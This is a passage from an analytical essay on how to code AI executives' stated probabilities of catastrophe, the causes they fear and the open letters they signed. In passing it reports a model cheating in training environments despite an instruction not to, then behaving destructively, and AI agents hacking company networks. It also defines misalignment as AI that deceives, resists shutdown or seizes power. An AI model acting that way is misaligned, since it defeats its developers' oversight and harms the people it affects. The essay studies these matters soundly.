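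Ibrahim was Google DeepMind's first chief operating officer, but her current post may not carry enough authority for her to count as a leader under the selection rule. She is in the table because her answer is typical. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, she told Royle, "It's not zero", and said that anything beyond that would be "just me guessing".

Hubinger doesn't qualify as a leader, since he runs a research team and not the company. His row is a useful comparison because in two sentences he specified the event, the deadline and a lower bound, and left out only the upper bound. His figure doesn't belong in Amodei's row just because they work for the same company.

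### "Not zero" and other words

"Not zero" rules out only 0%. A leader can truthfully say it whether they think the chance is one in a billion or 60%. LeCun, the best-known sceptic in the field, could say it too if he puts the chance at a thousandth of 1%. Coding Altman, Hassabis and Ibrahim as "above 0%" is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish their views from his.

"Not zero" suggests a low figure, since someone who privately thinks the chance is 60% probably wouldn't describe it that way. But a speaker may also use the phrase because they dislike giving numbers, as Ibrahim does, or because their employer does. People who acknowledge the risk without estimating it are best placed in a separate category.

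Wikipedia's note on Altman describes the risk as "Big enough to take seriously", and its note on Hassabis describes it as "Worth researching really carefully". Both phrases go further than "not zero", but they concern what to do about the risk rather than how likely it is. A person could reasonably want careful research into a 0.1% chance of extinction.

Research gives little support for converting verbal probabilities into numbers. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to put numbers on phrases from the reports of the UN's climate panel. The panel defines its phrases,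 with "very likely" meaning more than 90%, but the volunteers' numbers tended to be closer to 50% than the definitions were, even when the volunteers could look up the definitions.

Kent's colleagues disagreed about a phrase they had written themselves, and a coder guessing what an executive meant by an offhand remark has even less to go on. In March 2023, when CBS asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then settled on "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. A coder might well have translated that as 1% or 2%. The following year, Hinton put his own figure above 50%. He may have become more worried, but "not inconceivable" is consistent with either estimate.

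Some verbal statements imply a limit on the probability. Axios quotes Musk as saying of advanced AI, after launching a new model in July 2025, "Most likely it'll be good". If "most likely" means more likely than not, he put the chance of a bad outcome below 50%, which is consistent with his 20%. By contrast, Google's Sundar Pichai said that year that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". That implies no limit a coder could defend, so the coder should record the quote without a number.

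Wikipedia lists LeCun's probability of doom as less than 0.01%, but the note beneath reads "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", so someone seems to have converted a comparison into a percentage. In September 2026 Axios quoted him as saying that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and that any guess was a wild one. That comparison sets an upper limit only if we know how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. If he thought it was 5%, "a lot less likely" could mean 1% for AI, a hundred times Wikipedia's figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives another conversion of his view, "effectively zero".

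### Errors in Wikipedia's table

Wikipedia's table of P(doom) values is useful for finding sources, but checking a few rows against those sources shows that its figures are not reliable enough to copy.

In November 2026, Legg's row was dated 23 May 2025. That is the day an editor retrieved the web page for the cited interview, which took place in 2011. A study that used this date to examine how leaders reacted to ChatGPT would count a statement Legg made eleven years before the product's 2022 release as a reaction to it.

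Amodei's row gives 10–25% with the date 17 September 2025 and cites the report in which he said 25%. The range comes from 2023, so he didn't make the statement in the row on that date.

In a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia page, the row for Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gave 50%. According to the note underneath, that was his probability of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade. He combined it with a chance of more than 50% that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, and after weighing these and other inputs, Bengio put the risk at "around, like, 20 percent". By November, Wikipedia had corrected the row to 20%. A comparison of the two versions would show his estimate falling by 30 percentage points in eight months, although he had said nothing new and the change was only an editor's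 correction.

The row for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, changed from 50% to 10–90% between the same two copies. In the cited essay, he assumed that transformative AI would arrive soon and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The old figure of 50% is the midpoint of that range, but the range describes which views he finds reasonable and may not be his own estimate.

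Wikipedia's editors have fixed some of these errors and will probably fix others, so a figure can change with no explanation in a researcher's dataset. Anyone using the table should therefore save a dated copy.

### Comparing ranges

Most statistical methods take one number per person, but replacing a wide range with its midpoint can make uncertainty look like alarm. The midpoint of Legg's 5% to 50% is 27.5%, compared with 20% for Musk and 17.5% for Amodei in 2023. Legg would seem the most worried of the three, yet just before giving his range he had said "I don't know" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

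Percentage points are a poor scale for this subject. A rise from 0.01% to 1% and a rise from 20% to 21% are both about one point, but the first makes an event a hundred times more likely, while the second hardly matters. This is important because estimates vary so much. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses one set of expert answers in which estimates of extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly only on a logarithmic scale.

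Log-odds are better than ordinary logarithms for comparing leaders' stated probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 10% has odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9 and log-odds of −2.20, while 50% has log-odds of 0 and 90% has +2.20. Because the scale is symmetrical, the distance between two leaders' estimates is the same whether the coder records the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it, which isn't true of the logarithm of the probability itself.

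| Leader | Stated range | Range in log-odds | Midpoint in percentage points | Midpoint in log-odds, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2023) | 10–25% | −2.20 to −1.10 | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| Musk | 10–30% | −2.20 to −0.85 | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| Legg | 5–50% | −2.94 to 0 | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Below −9.21 | None | None |
| Altman, Hassabis, Ibrahim | Above 0% | Any value | None | None |

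The midpoint of Legg's range is 10 percentage points higher than Amodei's on one scale but less than 3 points higher on another. Nothing either man said determines which midpoint is correct, so a dataset should record both ends of each range and omit the midpoint. It should also record who proposed the range. Wikipedia lists 10–90% for Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, because an interviewer offered that range as his own guess and Leike replied that he would probably give the same one.

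Ranges still allow some rankings. One leader definitely ranks above another if the lowest value in the first leader's range is higher than the highest value in the second's. The seven leaders in the table form 21 pairs, and only 3 pass this test, those that place Amodei, Musk and Legg above LeCun. A researcher should report the other 18 pairs as undecided.

Even those three need checking, because the events and conditions differ. Amodei's figure covers civilisation-scale catastrophes, including those that don't end in extinction. His extinction risk would be below LeCun's 0.01% only if he thought that fewer than one in 1,000 of these catastrophes would end in extinction (0.01% ÷ 10%). Legg's figure is conditional on AI being "badly done", so his overall risk would be below LeCun's only if he thought the chance of that was below one in 500 (0.01% ÷ 5%). Neither seems likely, so it seems reasonable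 to rank both above LeCun.

They look less safe if LeCun's limit is really 1%, as his remark about nuclear war might allow. Amodei's probability of extinction could then fall below that limit if he thought fewer than one in ten such catastrophes would end in extinction, which many people would find reasonable. For Legg the threshold becomes one in five. Musk's lowest figure, 10% for the destruction of humanity, is still ten times LeCun's limit. So the only ranking that still holds is that Musk has stated a higher risk than LeCun, provided they had similar periods in mind. That was clear without a dataset, but it is better to find out how little we can conclude from the numbers before using them to rank people.

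### Guesses and signals

Some critics think the numbers are worthless however carefully anyone codes them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, say that P(doom) mainly serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". Their essay reprints, with a new preface, the argument they published in 2024 as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

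They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability. The first is past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is theory. Scientists can work out the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed many small impacts, but no comparable model exists for the future of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions.

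Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate the probability of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which was better. Someone who predicts elections very well could therefore give a 1% chance to an event whose real chance is one in a million, and no realistic track record would reveal the error.

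These are strong arguments against treating a leader's figure as a measurement of the danger, but much weaker ones against treating it as evidence of what the leader thinks. Even if Musk's 20% is a guess, it is his guess, and he may act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to less than their title might suggest. They oppose governments basing policy on the forecasts, but they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and in the 2024 essay they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

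Hinton gives a probability of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making "a wild guess" based on "gut feeling", as Axios reports. The dataset should record both his estimate and his low confidence in it. A weakly held guess may change from one day to the next for no particular reason, so a researcher with access to a leader could ask the same question twice, some months apart, and treat small differences as noise.

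More damagingly, the figures may not reflect beliefs at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay suggests that claiming a high P(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to show identity and commitment. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks lab employees for sorting themselves into under-10% and over-10% people. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people the forecasts might be partly a marketing strategy. A number chosen to fit in with colleagues or impress customers would vary with the leader's audience, whatever the leader privately believed.

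Signalling doesn't rule out sincerity, since people often join a group because they already agree with it. Follow-up questions can help show whether a leader has thought about the number. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of a series of disasters, from a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths up to the loss of 10% of the world's population. An interviewer could ask a lab leader for the chances of a similar series of disasters by different dates. The probabilities should fall as the disasters get worse and rise as the deadline gets later. Someone repeating a number they had picked up at work might give the same answer, such as 10%, to every question.

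Christiano's two estimates pass a simple version of this test, since he gives the broader event the higher probability. Amodei's estimate can't be tested because he has not given separate probabilities for the narrower events within his 25%. Passing would show that a leader had thought about the question, though a well-briefed executive could also give consistent answers without believing them.

A good question for a leader might be "If governments do no more than they do now, what is the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, and what is the chance that it kills everyone?" The interviewer should then ask whether the answer is the leader's own view or one adjusted for what colleagues think. None of the leaders' statements in the table answered a question that specific.

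## Coding which catastrophe a leader fears

Even a fully specified probability of catastrophe doesn't show which cause a leader fears, and leaders who fear different causes can favor opposite policies. Suppose two leaders each put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The first assigns 15 points to misalignment, 3 to misuse and 2 to a rival state using AI to dominate everyone else. The second assigns 2 points to misalignment, 3 to misuse and 15 to the rival state. A government proposes that labs in democratic countries pause for a year. Both leaders expect a pause to halve the risk from misalignment, double the risk from the rival and leave misuse unchanged. If the causes don't overlap, the first leader expects the total to fall to 7.5 + 3 + 4 = 14.5%, while the second expects it to rise to 1 + 3 + 30 = 34%. The first would therefore support the pause and the second would oppose it, even though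 both would get the same score on a single measure of concern.

Amodei describes this trade-off in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. He wants to resolve the tension by denying China advanced chips. A reply to him, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is reckless and international cooperation is the only adequate response. So knowing which cause of catastrophe a leader fears doesn't reveal which policy they favour.

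### A codebook for causes

The codebook below has three main codes, a residual code and a code for statements that give no cause. Its examples come from Amodei's essay, a February 2023 blog post by Altman quoted in Shin (2023), and a CNN interview with Hassabis reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* (Eadicicco and Stewart, 2025). The last example is Altman's January 2023 answer about the worst case.

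| Code | Definition | Include | Exclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, up to humans losing control of it | AI that deceives people, resists shutdown or takes power for itself | AI that does what its operator wants, however bad the result | Altman: "A misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world" |
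| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to do harm | Attacks with biological weapons, cyberattacks | Using AI to gain control that others cannot check | Hassabis: "A bad actor could repurpose those same technologies for a harmful end" |
| Power concentration | A person, company or state uses AI to gain control that others cannot check | Coups, conquest, mass surveillance, wealth great enough to capture a government | Ordinary market leadership; AI taking power for itself | Altman: "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too" |
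| Other | Accident, war, economic disruption, or another cause that the coder writes in | Mass unemployment, a war that AI sets off | Anything the three codes above cover | Amodei: AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years |
| Unstated | The leader describes a harm but gives no cause | Worst cases with no explanation | Passages where the question supplies the cause | Altman: "Lights out for all of us" |

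A passage can have several codes. The examples for misalignment and power concentration are two halves of one sentence by Altman, so a coder limited to one code would leave out half of it.

Coders should classify a leader's fear by what the leader means, because leaders use terms like "misalignment" in their own ways. In February 2024 Altman said that "very subtle societal misalignments" worried him more than killer robots (Nagpaul, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘very subtle societal misalignments’ with AI keep*). He seems to have meant a poor fit between AI and society, which belongs under "other" even though he used the word "misalignments". Amodei's "misuse for seizing power" belongs under power concentration, and his "autonomy risks" under misalignment. Coders should also match the terms in company documents to these categories, including the risk categories in Anthropic's share prospectus.

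For each code, the coder records separately whether the leader mentioned the risk, whether they ranked it first, and what probability they gave, in numbers or words. News From The States describes an event at which Altman raised three worries. He mentioned foreign adversaries using AI for harm, and loss of control, in which AI overpowers humans, which he said felt very unlikely but possible. He was most concerned that people could come to rely on AI without realising it. A count of mentions would give misuse, misalignment and dependence one point each. The fuller record also shows that he ranked dependence, coded as "other", first and gave misalignment a low probability in words.

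A risk counts as ranked first only if the leader compares it with others. Listing it first isn't enough, since speakers often begin with whatever is easiest to explain. The coder should also note which risks the leader compared, because a leader who says they fear biological attacks more than cyberattacks hasn't ranked either against misalignment.

### Hard cases

Theft of a model is a step towards harm, so its code depends on what the leader expects the thief to do. Terrorists using a stolen model to design a virus would be misuse, and a government using it to dominate its neighbours would be power concentration. If the leader fears that the model will copy itself out of the lab, the code is misalignment. If they mention only the theft, the cause is unstated. Amodei raises a similar case, in which a government seizes a data centre on its territory and uses the AI inside "for their own ends".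 He includes it in a list of threats to seize power, so the code is power concentration.

An AI agent that hacks after careless instructions is harder to code. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to obtain a file by any means, and it breaks into another company's network. If the leader blames the instruction, the cause is an accident. If the leader says that the agent ignored a prohibition, hid its actions or pursued something nobody asked for, the cause is misalignment. Amodei describes an experiment near the boundary between the two. Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat in training, but used training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions, which makes the cause sound like carelessness. But misalignment is the better code, because the model had broken an explicit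 rule and Amodei presents the episode as evidence of misalignment.

A leader who fears a government with perfectly obedient AI is describing power concentration, not misalignment. Amodei's main fear about military AI is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He applies this to democracies as well as dictatorships. His fear belongs under power concentration rather than misuse, even though it involves weapons, because it is about losing a check on power. If a leader also expects the state to use such weapons for mass killing, the passage should have both codes.

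"Losing to China" can refer to conquest, war or lost sales. Amodei writes that the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare", which would be coded as power concentration. He also criticises people who want America to win "in some general, unspecified economic battle", and a leader who meant only economic competition would get no catastrophe code. When a leader uses the phrase without explaining it, the coder should choose "unstated" and not assume the leader shares Amodei's reasons.

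The code for a statement about "loss of control" depends on who or what gains control. The code is misalignment if AI does, and power concentration if a person, company or state does. Sundar Pichai spoke of humanity losing control of its technology without saying who or what would gain control, so the code is "unstated".

### Altman at the UN Security Council

Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The coding below is based on press quotations, so a code may be missing because reporters left something out. The Council publishes verbatim records of its open meetings, and a coder should check every row against the record.

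Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* quotes Altman as saying there were "two ways that AI progress could go very badly", the first being that "we could lose control of the future to AI". indy100's *Sam Altman warns about the potential dangers of AI* reports that he went on to say AI might move so fast that people could no longer follow events or intervene. The code is misalignment because control would pass to AI. Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*, in Romanian, supports this code, since it reports him as saying that alignment techniques must advance at least as fast as the models' capabilities. This helps answer a coder who might object that he was describing speed and did not suggest that AI would have goals of its own.

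Mediafax lists excessive concentration of power as his second major risk. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* also reports a warning about power ending up in too few hands.

| What Altman said | Code | Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "we could lose control of the future to AI" | Misalignment | One of two ways AI could go "very badly" | None |
| Power could end up in too few hands (paraphrase); no person, company or country should impose its worldview | Power concentration | The other of the two | None |
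| AI could resemble "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray" | Other: economic disruption, doubtful | None | None |
| The industry must not accept "too much technological risk" | Unstated | None | None |
| Labs in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone | No risk code; record under policy | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Altman ranked both risks above everything else he raised, but he didn't say which was worse. The word "first" refers only to the order in which he discussed them. He had already named the same two risks in a post, so the address confirms his public position but isn't independent evidence of what he believes.

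Coders who rely on summaries of several speakers can attribute one leader's fears to another. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) says the technology leaders warned about humans losing control of AI and about systems getting into the wrong hands. A coder who applied this to Altman would add misuse to his list of fears and leave out power concentration. The "wrong hands" warning fits Amodei better, who warned that AI could enable "bioterrorists to create biological weapons", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

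### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026. It is about 20,000 words long, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. His answer has five parts, and the table gives the code and approximate length of each.

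| Part of the essay | Code | Ranking | Likelihood, in his words or in paraphrase | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | Misalignment | Not compared with the others | "a real risk with a measurable probability"; neither inevitable nor probable from first principles | 27,000 |
| Misuse for destruction | Misuse | Below seizing power; biology first within this part | "a serious risk of a major attack" | 20,000 |
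| Misuse for seizing power | Power concentration | Above misuse for destruction; China's ruling party first within this part | Possibly the default outcome inside China | 20,000 |
| Economic disruption | Other: economic disruption; also power concentration | Not compared with the others | He would bet "pretty strongly" against job markets adjusting as they have before | 20,000 |
| Indirect effects | Other: unforeseen results of rapid progress | Not compared with the others | None | 4,000 |

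The fourth part needs two codes because it covers two problems. One is that people lose their jobs. The other is that a few people become so rich that they effectively control government policy, while everyone else loses the influence they had because the economy needed their work.

Amodei doesn't say in the essay which of the five dangers he fears most. He writes that people should worry "likely substantially more" about large actors seizing power than about individuals and small groups causing destruction, but he never compares either with misalignment. In the part on destruction, he worries most about biology, because an attack could do so much damage and is so hard to defend against. Those reasons don't show that he thinks a biological attack is more likely than a cyberattack, and he says AI-led cyberattacks have already happened.

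The essay also gives no overall probability. Amodei says that nothing in it is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". His statement that the risks can be overcome and that humanity's "odds are good" if it acts decisively and carefully belongs under solvability, with the condition attached. Dividing the 25% he gave in September 2025 in proportion to the space each danger receives would misrepresent his views. The five parts total about 91,000 characters, with about 27,000 on misalignment and 20,000 each on misuse and power concentration. Misalignment would therefore get 25% × 27 ÷ 91 = 7.4%, and misuse and power concentration would each get 25% × 20 ÷ 91 = 5.5%, even though he says he is probably much more worried about power concentration than about misuse.

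The length of a section depends on how much there is to explain. Amodei's section on misalignment describes Anthropic's training methods and its research into how models work internally, and it answers several objections. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks Amodei was writing for people who know the basics but haven't thought much about the subject. Such readers probably need more help to imagine an AI that deceives its makers than to imagine a terrorist.

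Coding needs to be based on the essay itself, because news reports can reorder or omit its risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) starts its list of warnings with job losses, which come fourth in the essay. Quartz summarizes the essay's risks as bioterrorism, autocracy, upheaval in jobs and further concentration of wealth, leaving out misalignment, the longest part. A coder using Axios might conclude that Amodei mainly fears unemployment, and one using Quartz might conclude that he isn't worried about AI escaping human control.

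The audience also affects which threats a leader lists. According to Yeni Şafak, Amodei named bioterrorism and AI advancing beyond its developers' control as the two main threats when he spoke at the Security Council. In January, he had ranked the Chinese state first among those who might seize power. China is a permanent member of the Council, so he may have left it out to be tactful.

### Hassabis in Dublin

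At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Hassabis discussed a run of incidents in which AI agents had hacked into corporate networks. He called them "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. He said they weren't that major because the systems weren't that powerful yet, but that they could become major in the next year or couple of years if companies and governments didn't do more to secure the systems. He also wanted the industry to adopt the kind of practices that biology and the nuclear sector use to protect critical systems.

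These remarks give a period and a condition but no probability, and the cause is unclear. AI agents carried out the hacks, which suggests misalignment. But "securing these systems" could also mean preventing accidents or keeping out criminals, and in the quoted remarks Hassabis blames neither the agents nor the people who set them up. The summary in The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) refers to the technology's "potential for harm", which doesn't identify the cause either. The safest code is "unstated", with a note that misalignment and accident are the most likely causes. Severity is also uncertain, because a major security incident could be far smaller than a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

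In June 2025, before these incidents, Hassabis told CNN that he worried about bad actors and about keeping autonomous AI under control. Eadicicco and Stewart write that misuse concerned him most, but in the words they quote he says only that "both of those risks are important". His remarks to CNN and in Dublin don't show that he moved from fearing misuse to fearing misalignment, because the 2025 ranking is the reporters' paraphrase, he gave no ranking in Dublin, and by then hacking was in the news.

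Recent incidents increase how often leaders mention a related risk, because people ask about them. Suppose a coder samples 12 answers from a leader in the year before a series of hacks, and 2 of them (17%) mention misalignment. In the year after, 7 of 12 (58%) do, but 5 of those 7 are replies to questions about the hacks. Of the 7 answers to other questions, 2 (29%) mention misalignment. Most of the increase disappears, and with so few answers the rest could be chance. Each row should therefore show whether the question, or the event where the leader spoke, raised an incident.

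The coder shouldn't discard the prompted answers, though, because a leader may reasonably have raised their estimate of the risk after seeing agents break into real companies. A better sign of a changed belief would be a new ranking or probability, or a warning about misalignment in reply to a question about something else.

### Fear of a rival's power

LeCun's main fear is that a few companies will control AI. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of lobbying for rules that would let them capture the industry. He wrote that if campaigns to frighten people about AI succeeded, a small number of companies would inevitably control it, which he called a catastrophe. This statement gets the code "power concentration", with a probability close to 100% conditional on those campaigns succeeding. He regards centralised control as a greater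 danger than AI wiping out humanity, a risk he puts near zero.

A scale that measured concern only by fear of extinction would rank LeCun lowest, even though he and Altman both warn about power in too few hands. They differ over whether AI might take that power for itself. Amodei writes in his essay that, as he understands it, LeCun thinks AI has no source from which dangerous impulses could arise. Because this is a rival's account, it doesn't belong in LeCun's own row, but it fits his low estimate.

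LeCun's fear also suited his employer, Meta, which was giving away its models for others to build on. Strict licensing would have threatened that strategy. Amodei's fear of China supports the case for export controls that hold back Chinese competitors, and Quartz describes his warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital". These interests don't show that either man is insincere. LeCun has since left Meta, so a coder can check whether he still expresses the same fear.

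The codebook can capture some of this by recording whose power the leader fears. LeCun named the heads of three rival labs. Altman's warning at the UN covered any person, company or country, which includes OpenAI. Amodei listed AI companies among the threats and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. But he placed them last of four, behind China, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. A warning that covers the speaker's own company is better evidence of sincere concern than one aimed only at competitors, but the speaker risks little by giving it if nobody expects the company to give up any power as a result.

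## What signing or not signing an open letter reveals

Signing an open letter can require as little sacrifice as giving a speech, but signatures are easier to compare than speeches because everyone who signs a given letter endorses the same words. Since 2023, people who run AI labs, or went on to run one, have signed four public letters about catastrophic risk or about slowing AI down. The letters ask for such different things that a researcher can't treat signatures on different letters as equivalent.

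### What each text commits a signer to

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. The letter, reposted in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale, but warned that their answers might not reflect the signatories' views. A coder should therefore attribute to signers only the positions in the letter itself.

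Signers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that they did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it, so the cause is "unstated" in the codebook's terms.

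The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It mentions specific harms only in an introductory paragraph, where they range from economic obsolescence to extinction. Someone who fears mass unemployment but puts the risk of extinction near zero could therefore sign. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters, who probably don't all agree on what the danger is.

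Employees of frontier labs released *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They also say there is "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but they ask only for the ability to slow down, in case society needs it.

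| Text | What signers want | Who would have to act | What a signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | Probability of catastrophe |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Nobody specified | Probability, cause and remedy |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until two conditions hold | Nobody specified | Probability, and which harm the signer fears |
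| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down | The US government | Probability, and whether to use the tools |

The pause letter and the superintelligence statement are mainly policy demands. The extinction statement comes closest to a statement of belief, but it is compatible with a low estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people at 0.1% could sincerely call that risk a global priority, because it amounts to 8 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 7 million that countries reported from COVID-19.

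### Who signed

In the table below, "not listed" means that the name is not among the signatories the organisers display. For the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, it means that the name is not among the signatories mentioned in press reports and the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies. A researcher should search the complete lists before treating "not listed" as a refusal to sign.

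| Leader | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Not listed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed; OpenAI endorsed it |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Not listed | Signed | Not listed | Signed; Anthropic endorsed it |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Not listed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Signed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
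| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Peng Zhang, Z.ai | Not listed | Not listed | Signed | Not listed |

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, is the source for the company endorsements. Altman presumably approved OpenAI's endorsement, so it is weak evidence of what he believes, but it shouldn't be listed as a signature in his row.

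Musk signed the pause letter, The Decoder reports, but not the extinction statement two months later. This is poor evidence that he was unconcerned. In September 2023 he told US senators there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", according to the Future of Life Institute's index. The organisers may not have asked him to sign, or he may not have wanted to appear alongside Altman, with whom he had fallen out.

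The index nevertheless lists two signatures for xAI, from its co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Musk did not announce the company until July 2023, so either they signed after the statement's release or the Center for AI Safety updated their job titles. Their signatures don't show what Musk believed in either case.

At Microsoft, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed the extinction statement. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, is not listed, and his subordinates' signatures don't show what he believes. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, but as head of the start-up Inflection AI, before he joined Microsoft in 2024. A dataset that listed him under Microsoft would count a signature the company didn't have at the time.

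The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then adds that "leaders from Meta have not signed". LeCun's missing signature is easy to explain, because he has called worries about an existential threat "complete B.S." In July 2017 Zuckerberg called doomsday warnings about AI "really negative" and "pretty irresponsible", and the Future of Life Institute describes him and LeCun as the strongest opposing voices on existential risk among the major companies. Disagreement is therefore a likely reason Zuckerberg didn't sign, but his 2017 remark was almost six years old by then. The press release also doesn't list the people the Center approached, so the Center may never have asked him to sign.

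By 2026 Meta had a different chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that AI would lead to "unprecedented social and safety risks". This doesn't show that anyone at Meta changed their mind, since a different person was responding to a different text. Zhao's counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, also signed.

The list kept growing after publication, so someone who checked only the first copy could have mistaken a late signer for someone who had refused to sign. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy with 1,134 signatories on the day of its release. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290, including OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the programmer Willison later counted 1,324.

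### Refusing a pause

Amodei is the clearest example of a leader who was worried about catastrophe but opposed a pause. Seven months after the pause letter, he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

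Amodei gave that explanation three years later, and he had a commercial interest in not pausing. But the reasoning is coherent whatever his motives were. A pause reduces risk only if someone does something useful during it, so the case for one depends on its timing and on whether the problem can be solved, as well as on the size of the danger. Someone who thought catastrophe very likely might still have refused to sign because they thought six months was too short, expected some labs to ignore the pause, or wanted to save it for more dangerous models.

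Signing the 2023 pause letter didn't prove that someone was very worried about catastrophic risk. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected OpenAI most, since it had built GPT-4 and was ahead of its rivals. Elon Musk, who signed the letter and announced xAI less than four months later, could have wanted a pause for safety, for competitive reasons or for both.

### Why short statements attract mild and strong concern alike

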